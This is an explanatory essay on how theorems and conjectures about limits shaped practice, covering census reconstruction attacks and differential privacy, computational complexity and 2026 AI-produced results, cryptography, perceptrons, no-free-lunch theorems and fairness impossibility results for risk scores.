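The researchers next tried to put names to the records. An attacker with a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates can look for a record with the same block, sex and age, and read off the person's race and ethnicity. The researchers tested this with commercial lists bought around 2010, but the lists were poor, and only 37% of their entries matched a census record on person, block, sex and age group. They also used a list taken from the census itself, to represent an attacker with better information.

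*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) reports an early result from the Bureau's researchers that led to a long dispute. They found that an attacker with an accurate list could identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population.

### Would guessing do as well?

Muralidhar objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each assigns different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating the largest possible difference between any two reconstructions. The difference is zero for the 70% of blocks with only one solution, and at most 20.1% of records nationwide could be wrong, again ignoring exact ages. This is a strong reply, although it applies to the swapped file rather than people's original answers.

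Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota argued in 2022 that the experiment lacked a control group. On a block with many residents, a record with a random age and sex will often match somebody. If nearly everyone there is White, guessing "White" will usually be right. They concluded that chance would produce most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

Abowd and colleagues replied that Ruggles and Van Riper had let several invented records match the same real person, which inflated the number of chance matches. They also tested the attack on people who were the only ones of their sex and age group on the block, and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for these people. On the blocks with one solution, the attack was right for 3.4 million of them, with 95% accuracy.

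The critics had a point about the 58% figure, because it includes people whose race anyone could have guessed from their neighbours. The newer figure is better evidence of a leak, but it covers only about 1% of the population. It could underestimate the danger, because the researchers used less than a fifth of the table sets. They note that tables on households could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted or someone is in a same-sex marriage.

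### Who set the budget?

By the time of this exchange, the Bureau had used differential privacy for the 2020 census. John Abowd, its chief scientist, had led the change. The Bureau left the state totals exact, since they determine how many seats each state gets in Congress. It added noise to more detailed counts, then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the figures for small areas added up to those for larger ones. Differential privacy does not require these adjustments, and they introduced further errors.

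In June 2021, the Bureau set ε at 19.61 for the data used to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing. It had used a total ε of 12.2 for test data released two months earlier, and raised it after users asked for more accuracy.

Officials chose both numbers by weighing the value of a more accurate map against a higher risk of exposing somebody. No theorem determined that choice. Dinur and Nissim had shown that an agency must accept errors or publish less, and the definition of differential privacy allows any positive ε. The officials leaned heavily towards accuracy. Taken literally, ε = 19.61 would let one person's data make some result about 300 million times as likely.

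This is a limit on the worst case, and the budget covers a huge number of statistics, so the real danger may be far smaller. But a mathematical guarantee this loose offers little reassurance by itself, so the case for the 2020 system rests more on tests. Abowd and colleagues report that the system defeated their reconstruction attack, while more suppression or swapping either failed to protect people or damaged the redistricting data too much. Some of these researchers helped build the system, so studies by outsiders are particularly important.

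Those studies disagreed. In 2021 Christopher Kenny and colleagues, who worked with the test data, warned that the noise would make it harder to draw districts with equal populations and would distort counts in ways that depended on an area's racial and partisan mix. Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues studied Texas and found that mapmakers could still balance populations and detect racially polarised voting. The disagreement may be partly due to scale, since errors that cancel out in a congressional district can matter in a small town's council ward.

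Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method. A panel of federal judges declined to block it in June 2021, and the state later dropped the case. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), mapmakers across the country then drew districts from the noisy data.

America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, brought another lawsuit in 2025 seeking new 2020 results without the noise, but a court ruled that it had sued too late. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports that the new version of the suit no longer challenges differential privacy. It focuses on imputation, the statistical method the Bureau uses to fill in missing people.

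### The ban on noise

In 2025 the Bureau was planning to use noise again. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* explains that a working group compared ten methods of protecting block populations, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping. The group judged them on seven criteria, such as whether the Bureau could measure the remaining risk, and chose noise with a formal privacy guarantee. State totals would again be exact. The Bureau had not yet decided how much noise to add.

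The page now carries a notice that its information is out of date. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to any statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes "coarsening" the preferred method: publishing less detail, for example by rounding or combining areas. The agencies may withhold numbers only as a last resort.

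The ban also prevents the Census Bureau from returning to record swapping, the method it used in 2010. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, compare the new rules to the standards for the 1980 census.

The order gives no reason for the ban, according to Quinterno's *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (2026), a guide from North Carolina's state government. Bureau officials have since said that noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain, and that the department puts accuracy ahead of confidentiality and detail. The department treats this as a policy choice it can make without public review. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods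 Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls it highly unusual to override the agencies' technical judgement in this way.

Ranking accuracy, confidentiality and detail is a policy choice, and the 2003 theorem doesn't imply any particular order. But the theorem holds whatever ranking a government chooses, and it applies to every kind of error, including rounding. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, likewise argues that banning a tool doesn't eliminate the tradeoff.

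Rounding counts can still reveal a person's answer. Suppose the Bureau rounds to the nearest 5, and an attacker knows that 12 residents of a block were born abroad but is unsure about one other resident. The Bureau publishes 10 if the true count is 12 and 15 if it is 13, so the attacker learns the last person's answer with certainty. Properly chosen noise would have prevented this. Rounded counts also don't always add up to their totals.

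Withholding numbers has a similar weakness. If a table omits the number of Asian households on a block but shows 20 households in all and 19 in the other groups, anyone can subtract to find the missing one. The Bureau then has to withhold more numbers to protect the first. Under the order, it can meet its legal duty only by publishing much less about small places. Such places are common, and Quinterno notes that 59% of North Carolina's towns and cities have at most 2,500 residents.

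Abowd, who has left the Bureau, told NPR that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and would lose so much detail that most mapmakers would find it unusable. A department spokesperson defended the order as a way to keep public confidence while protecting privacy, and said "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined trust. The spokesperson did not reply when asked for examples.

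In August 2026 the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey, while it worked out how to comply with the ban. It expects the survey to switch fully to new methods by 2029. For the 2030 census, it plans to release trial data in mid-2027 so that users can comment. A new administration could revoke the order before the count, but the Bureau would by then have lost years of preparation.

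The 2030 census may also ask about citizenship, a more sensitive question. Hardy (2026) reported in *Counted* in October that the White House budget office was reviewing proposals to add the question and to reclassify noncitizens as nonresidents. If the Bureau published exact tables of citizenship by block, an attacker could try to recover each person's citizenship the way the 2010 experiment recovered race.

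## What happens when the limit is only conjectured?

Dinur and Nissim proved their limit on accurate statistics, but many of the limits that engineers work with are conjectures, or theorems that hold only if a conjecture is true. If someone refutes the conjecture, the consequences depend on what engineers were using it for.

### Advice from an unproved premise

The best-known conditional limit concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, it is easy to check that no two neighbouring regions on a map share a colour, even if finding the colouring took years. P is the class of questions that a program can answer quickly from scratch. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*². P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some NP questions have no quick method.

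A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, an engineer translates a known NP-hard problem into it. If P ≠ NP, no method for the new problem can be both quick and correct on every input.

Michael Garey and David Johnson turned this into practical advice in their 1979 textbook, *Computers and Intractability*. They imagine an employee whose boss wants a fast method for a design problem. The employee can't find one or prove that none exists, but can prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that many famous experts couldn't find one either. The employee should then stop looking for a fast, exact, general method and try approximations or special cases.

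Approximation also has limits. Suppose an engineer wants to divide the machines in a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Since the 1990s a fast method has guaranteed at least 87.8% of the maximum. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this makes it NP-hard to improve even slightly on the guarantees of this kind of method for many problems. Engineers now have good reason not to look for a fast method with a better guarantee for every network.

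### Solvers that succeed anyway

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the standard NP-complete problem, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. The problem is to decide whether some setting of *n* switches satisfies every rule in a list. Each rule specifies positions for a few switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. Chip designers use SAT to find out whether any input makes two versions of a circuit behave differently.

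There are 2^*n* settings of *n* switches, but modern SAT solvers often handle industrial problems with more than a million switches. They learn from dead ends. Suppose a solver turns switch A on and switch B off, and finds that the rules then require switch C to be both on and off. It adds the rule "A off or B on", which eliminates a quarter of all the settings. Researchers only partly understand why this works so well on industrial problems, but it helps that one choice often forces many others.

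This does not contradict the theory, which concerns the worst case. The same solvers can fail on much smaller problems, such as whether 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes. The answer is obviously no, and the problem has only 420 switches, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning behind most solvers needs exponentially many steps on problems of this type as the number of pigeons grows. His theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP. Solvers that can count avoid the difficulty.

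Garey and Johnson were therefore right to rule out a fast method for every input, but their advice was not a reason to stop seeking exact answers. Industrial SAT problems are in effect one of the special cases they recommended, although nobody has managed to define that case precisely in advance. An engineer with an NP-hard problem should try a solver on real examples before settling for an approximation.

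### A stronger conjecture falls

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. That month Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP about formulas built from addition and multiplication. Researchers have considered it a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about SAT, holds that the worst-case time for SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and researchers used it to derive lower bounds for many other problems. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that the hypothesis is false.

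The lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) no longer have a valid premise, but SAT solvers are no faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The result also does not show that P = NP, so Garey and Johnson's premise could still be true. A running time of 2^√*n*, for example, grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of *n*.

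### The *n* log *n* barrier

The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured at a Moscow seminar that no method could be fundamentally faster. Within about a week, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba disproved the conjecture by finding a faster method.

To multiply 12 by 34, Karatsuba's method calculates 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. The number of tens is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. This takes three multiplications instead of four. Repeatedly splitting *n*-digit numbers in half and applying the same trick reduces the total to about *n*^1.58 steps.

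Even faster methods treat the digits as the coefficients of a polynomial. For example, 1234 is the value of *x*³ + 2*x*² + 3*x* + 4 at *x* = 10. In *What AI math is like*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) multiplies 1234 by 5678 this way. The product of the two polynomials has the coefficients 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens gives 7,006,652.

Calculating those coefficients directly would again take about *n*² steps. But the values of a polynomial at enough points also determine it, and multiplying values takes only one multiplication per point. The Fourier transform converts coefficients into values, and its inverse converts them back.

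The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, saves work by pairing each point *x* with −*x*. Even powers have the same value at both points and odd powers differ only in sign, so most of the calculation for one point can be reused for the other. If the points are suitably chosen, the same saving applies at every stage. The FFT therefore takes about log₂ *n* rounds of *n* steps each, or *n* log₂ *n* steps in total. MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones all use it.

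In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in *n* log *n* log log *n* steps, and conjectured that *n* log *n* was possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, made public in 2019, confirmed this. One article about the result was titled *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019), but CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* pointed out that nobody had proved *n* log *n* was the limit.

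Some proof supported the belief that computing the Fourier transform takes on the order of *n* log *n* operations. According to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Jacques Morgenstern showed in 1973 that *n* log *n* operations are necessary if no constant in the calculation is larger than 1 in absolute value. The FFT meets this condition, so it was easy to regard it as a technicality. Later proofs relied on other restrictions.

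On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that perform both tasks in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Harvey (2026) remarked in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the results OpenAI released that day had been expected to be true, but this one had not.

The new multiplication algorithm takes about *n* (log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, where ε was initially 2^−182. Even ignoring constant factors, log *n* would have to reach 2^(2^182), a number with more digits than the Earth has atoms, before this halved the work. Harvey still called the improvement enormous. All the progress from 1971 to 2019 had removed a factor of log log *n*, and any positive power of log *n* eventually outgrows log log *n*.

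On November 24, OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform with a computer-checked proof that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough and that no method can use fewer. The theorem applies to linear circuits, the standard model for this task, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The weights can be any constants, so Morgenstern's restriction did matter. The upper bound includes an extra factor of (log *n*)^δ, where δ can be arbitrarily small.

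The lower bound uses the table of numbers that defines the Fourier transform. If a circuit could compute the transform with too few operations, this table would be the sum of a very repetitive table and a small number of corrections. OpenAI's proof shows that the table is too irregular for that.

Experts made the opposite mistake about multiplying square matrices, which are *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, by believing in a fast method that does not exist. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the time could be reduced to roughly *n*². OpenAI proved that the right exponent is 9/4. Decades of failed attempts are some evidence for a limit, but they may only reflect the ideas that people have tried.

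### What the faster transform is worth

For 2^20 (about a million) samples, log *n* is 20 and its square root is about 4.5. The FFT's formula gives 21 million operations and the new one gives 4.7 million, so the largest possible reduction is a factor of about 4.5.

But both formulas leave out constant factors. If the new method needs ten times as many operations as its formula gives, and the FFT needs exactly the number its formula gives, the new method takes 47 million operations, more than twice as many as the FFT. It catches up only when √(log *n*) reaches 10, which takes 2^100 samples. As Maier notes, OpenAI's paper gives no explicit constants. The model also ignores the time it takes to move data to and from memory, which dominates in real FFT programs, and it allows calculations to use constants so large that rounding errors could ruin the result.

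Vitalik calls most of the recent algorithmic results "galactic", meaning faster only on inputs larger than anyone will ever use. The 2019 multiplication algorithm was already galactic. According to *Integer multiplication in n log n time* (2019), its estimates apply only when *n* is at least 2^(1729^12), while GMP, a widely used software library, relies on the 1971 method.

Disproving the conjecture does not change the engineering rule "use the FFT". Engineers adopted the FFT because it ran fast on their machines, and it still does.

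### When the limit is the product

The discovery of a faster algorithm harms engineers who encrypt messages but not those who process sound, because encryption with short keys is secure only if no fast way to break it exists.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that encryption is secure. It would show that some instances of NP-hard problems are hard, but the instances people meet may be easy, as the success of SAT solvers shows. Encryption needs a problem that is hard for almost every randomly chosen key. RSA, one of the main systems for exchanging keys and signing messages, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Its main rival relies on a problem involving elliptic curves. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer would solve both quickly.

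Standards bodies are therefore introducing post-quantum systems. Many of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position seems to be hard, but this is also an unproved assumption.

### What the laboratories found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the first public findings in July. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was still evaluating. The model also sped up an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither finding affected systems in use.

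On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow shorter keys. Four days later, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need astronomically large quantum computers to threaten today's systems, and that it did not affect lattices without such structure.

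A separate set of findings is mostly secret. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information on the same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

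Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and a software patch would not remove them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods.

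Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (July 2026) explains that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. An attack that only makes an enormous computation smaller is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. The public can't do either kind of check here. The companies' plans are some evidence that they take the problem seriously. They had expected to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

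Goldwasser's article appeared the day before the joint statement, which cites it. She supports careful disclosure, especially when engineers need time to repair systems, but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two laboratories also have an interest in continuing their work. Still, the argument is strong for cryptography, where the main evidence that a problem is hard is that capable people have tried and failed to solve it.

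### How engineers hedge

Engineers can't prove that their assumptions hold, so they try to limit the damage if one fails, for example by adding a safety margin. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, three more than the version that Claude attacked, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports. In October, Green was pessimistic about how AI would affect ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more optimistic because cryptographers tend to over-engineer.

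Longer keys also provide a margin. Breaking a typical 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^128 steps with the best published method for ordinary computers, which is the square root of the number of possible keys. Vitalik mentions a rumour of an attack that would take only the cube root, or about 2^85 steps. A million computers each doing a trillion steps a second would then need about a year and a half, compared with eleven trillion years using the published method. If the rumour were true, 384-bit keys would restore the original margin.

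Longer keys help little if the conjectured limit fails completely. If an attack took *k*³ steps for a *k*-bit key, doubling the key's length would make the attacker's work only eight times greater, and would also increase the user's work.

In case the conjecture turns out to be false, engineers try to make the algorithm replaceable, which they call cryptographic agility. When two computers connect, they first agree on a method that both support, so an operator can add a new method and later remove the old one. Removal is often slow because old devices may support nothing else. As long as the old method remains, an attacker who can interfere with the negotiation may be able to make both sides use it. Replacing the method also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

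Many web browsers combine two methods, one using elliptic curves and one using lattices, to produce a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. This takes a little extra data and computing time, and it protects recorded messages too, provided that no single discovery breaks both methods.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing of AI codebreaking could hardly be better, because engineers are already replacing their algorithms and can discard weak candidates before anyone depends on them. He made two exceptions. The first is if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers use. The second is if we live in what Impagliazzo called Minicrypt, a world where people who already share a short key can still encrypt messages, but strangers cannot agree on a key over a public line. No replacement algorithm would help there, so an online shop would have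 to get a key to each new customer some other way.

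## Did limits on learning machines steer research and policy well?

Experts who trusted the *n* log *n* limit on multiplication knew that nobody had proved it. With learning machines, people have more often drawn conclusions that a valid theorem did not support. Some took a proof about the simplest neural networks to apply to all of them. Others concluded from later theorems that no learning method is better than any other, or that a risk score can be fair in only one respect.

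### What a single layer cannot do

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that learns to classify pictures. The Mark 1 version, described in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), had a grid of 400 input points and 512 "association units", each connected to at most 40 of the points. The association units fed eight output units. Each output unit multiplied each incoming signal by a weight, added up the results, and output 1 if the total exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise.

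Training changes only the weights of the output units. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights can perform a task, training will find a set that does in a finite number of steps. But for some tasks, no such weights exist.

The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit could compute it, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

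- For inputs 0 and 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so *a* > *t*.
- For inputs 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so *b* > *t*.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions give *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition.

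Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the output's total. If each input has a weight of 1, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the required outputs.

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) examined what a perceptron can do if each association unit can compute any function, but only of part of the picture. The book defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of points that any one unit takes as input. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) had already proved that computing parity, or whether the number of black points is odd, requires at least one unit that takes the whole picture as input.

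The proof uses symmetry. Suppose a perceptron computes parity for *n* points, and each unit depends on at most *k* of them. Rearranging the points does not change the parity, so we can average the perceptron's total over every rearrangement. This average is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in *m*, the number of black points. It must be above the threshold when *m* is odd and not above it when *m* is even, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

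Minsky and Papert also studied connectedness, the question of whether all the black parts of a picture join up. A perceptron cannot always answer this correctly if each of its units covers only a small area. One example is a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a change at either end joins them, but changes at both ends leave two pieces again. This is exclusive-or again, with the two ends as the inputs. No unit covers both ends, so the two changes affect the perceptron's total independently. If each change alone raises the total above the threshold, both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected.

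If each unit can see points anywhere but only up to a maximum number, that maximum has to grow without limit as the picture grows. An ordinary program that traces the outline step by step needs little memory, about 40 squares of a Turing machine's tape for a million points. The theorems therefore support a sensible design rule against relying on a single weighted sum of local evidence to judge a global property.

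### The guess beside the theorems

None of these proofs rules out networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had noted in 1967 that an extra layer of threshold units makes parity easy to compute, although they expected connectedness to remain impractical. In the book they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They had some reason for doubt, because nobody yet had a reliable way to train the earlier layers.

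David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a review in 1970. He wrote that perceptron researchers saw the single-layer machine as only "a temporary handhold". He also questioned the choice of tests. People cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a machine meant to imitate human vision need not either. This reply is fair for a model of the brain but weaker for a machine meant for practical use.

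### Did the book stop the money?

According to the popular history, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* persuaded funders to abandon neural networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert compared this account to a fairy tale and wrote ironically about his role in it.

Olazaran interviewed many of the researchers and found that they had known about the problem for years, which does not fit the popular history well. A 1961 review used exclusive-or as its example, and in 1962 Rosenblatt counted connectedness among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

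By 1969 two of the main American groups had already left the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford repeatedly failed to train several layers, and around 1965 it turned to adaptive filters, which later cancelled echoes on telephone lines. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute was running out of money and ideas. It switched to symbolic AI, the approach Minsky and Papert favoured, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules.

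Rosenblatt continued, but struggled to pay for large machines. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at Rosenblatt's main backer, the Office of Naval Research, recalled that it had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while the defence agency ARPA could provide millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. American science funding had also grown more slowly from about 1965. An amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget then restricted the Pentagon to funding research with direct military relevance, and a senior colleague at Cornell blamed this for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants.

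The book cannot have caused the first departures, but its arguments may have contributed to them. Minsky had criticised perceptrons in print in 1961, and according to Olazaran, many of the book's arguments were common knowledge by the mid-1960s. Minsky and Papert said they wanted, in part, to stop people wasting money and effort on such machines.

In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that people came to read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end because symbolic AI was on the rise and needed legitimacy. His interviews and dates support this better than his sociological theory does. The theory assumes that scientific disputes never end just because one side is technically superior, which leaves little room for another conclusion. Researchers also faced a real technical obstacle, and Widrow named the failure to train several layers as the main reason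 for leaving the field. The book probably did more to keep researchers away in the 1970s than to drive them out in the 1960s.

In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and networks with many layers now dominate AI. The book's theorems about single-layer machines are still true, but its guess about machines with more layers was wrong. That guess was all the book offered funders deciding whether to support work on more layers.

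### No free lunch

Unlike the perceptron theorems, which concern one kind of machine, the no-free-lunch theorems cover every learning method. In 1996 David Wolpert published a version for learning from examples, and a year later he and William Macready published one for optimisation, the search for the best of many options.

Suppose a program has to label four photographs as "cat" or "not cat" and is given the right labels for three. There are 16 ways to label all four. Only two match the three known labels, and they differ on the fourth. If all 16 are equally likely, the program has an even chance of being right about the fourth, whatever it predicts.

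The same argument works for any number of photographs. If every labelling is equally likely, every method gets half the unseen photographs right on average, even one that always predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests. With ten possible labels instead of two, the average falls to one in ten. The optimisation theorem similarly shows that any two search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average across all possible problems.

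People often use the no free lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose learning method exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular fields, according to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). But this conclusion holds only if real problems are spread evenly over all possible problems, which they are not.

Almost all possible lists of yes-or-no labels look like the results of coin tosses. There are far fewer short programs than long lists, so fewer than one list in a thousand can come from a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. Labels that people care about usually have much shorter descriptions, because things that share a label, such as cats, tend to resemble one another.

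*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's relevance depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a method's preferences match them. A general preference for simple patterns is enough to learn simple patterns in any field. Practical methods can only approximate this preference, because no program can calculate the length of the shortest description of every dataset.

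The theorem shows that a method cannot learn without favouring some patterns over others before it sees any data. But it gives no reason to expect specialised methods to beat general ones on practical problems. Only experiments can show which do better, and general methods often have. For example, one network design, the transformer, now works well for text, images and sound.

### Two ways to be fair

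COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been labelled low-risk.

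Northpointe replied that the label meant the same for both groups, since about the same proportion of Black and white defendants with a high-risk label went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they are connected, using four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the fraction of the group that reoffends.
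- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the fraction of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the fraction of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk label.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the fraction of people who reoffend but have a low-risk label.

Suppose a group has *N* people. Then *pN* of them reoffend, and *pN*(1 − FNR) of these have a high-risk label. They make up a fraction PPV of everyone with that label. The number of people who have the label but do not reoffend is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV times as large. Dividing this by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number who do not reoffend, gives

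FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, they must have different false-positive rates. For example, take two groups of 3,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Of these, high-risk label | 975 | 780 |
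| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Of these, high-risk label | 650 | 520 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A designer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 29%, but one of the other measures would have to change. If the positive predictive value stays at 60%, the score must miss 57% of the people in group A who reoffend, up from 35%. If the false-negative rate stays at 35% instead, a high-risk label means a 69% chance of reoffending in group A and 60% in group B. Judges would then have a reason to treat the same label differently in each group.

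In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPVs and equal FNRs, these base rates would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was closer to 2, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The theorem made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable once the PPVs were equal, but it did not determine how large it would be.

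Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They required calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also required both groups to have the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average score among people who do not.

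A short calculation shows why the conditions conflict. Let *a* be the average score for reoffenders in both groups, and *b* the average for everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p*₁ = *p*₁*a* + (1 − *p*₁)*b* for the first group, and the same equation holds for the second group with *p*₂. Subtracting one from the other gives *p*₁ − *p*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*a* − *b*). If the base rates differ, *a* − *b* must be 1, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

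The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges who estimate risk themselves as well as to software. The conflict was not entirely new. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

### Choosing which error to avoid

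Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend a way to resolve the conflict. The right choice depends on what happens to people labeled high-risk.

Chouldechova considered a simple policy under which everyone labelled high-risk gets a longer sentence. If the label adds ten months, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average 1.4 months more than their counterparts in group B, because group A's false-positive rate is 14 percentage points higher. But if a school uses a score to offer tutoring to pupils at risk of failing, a high-risk label is a benefit, and the worse mistake is to miss a pupil who needs help.

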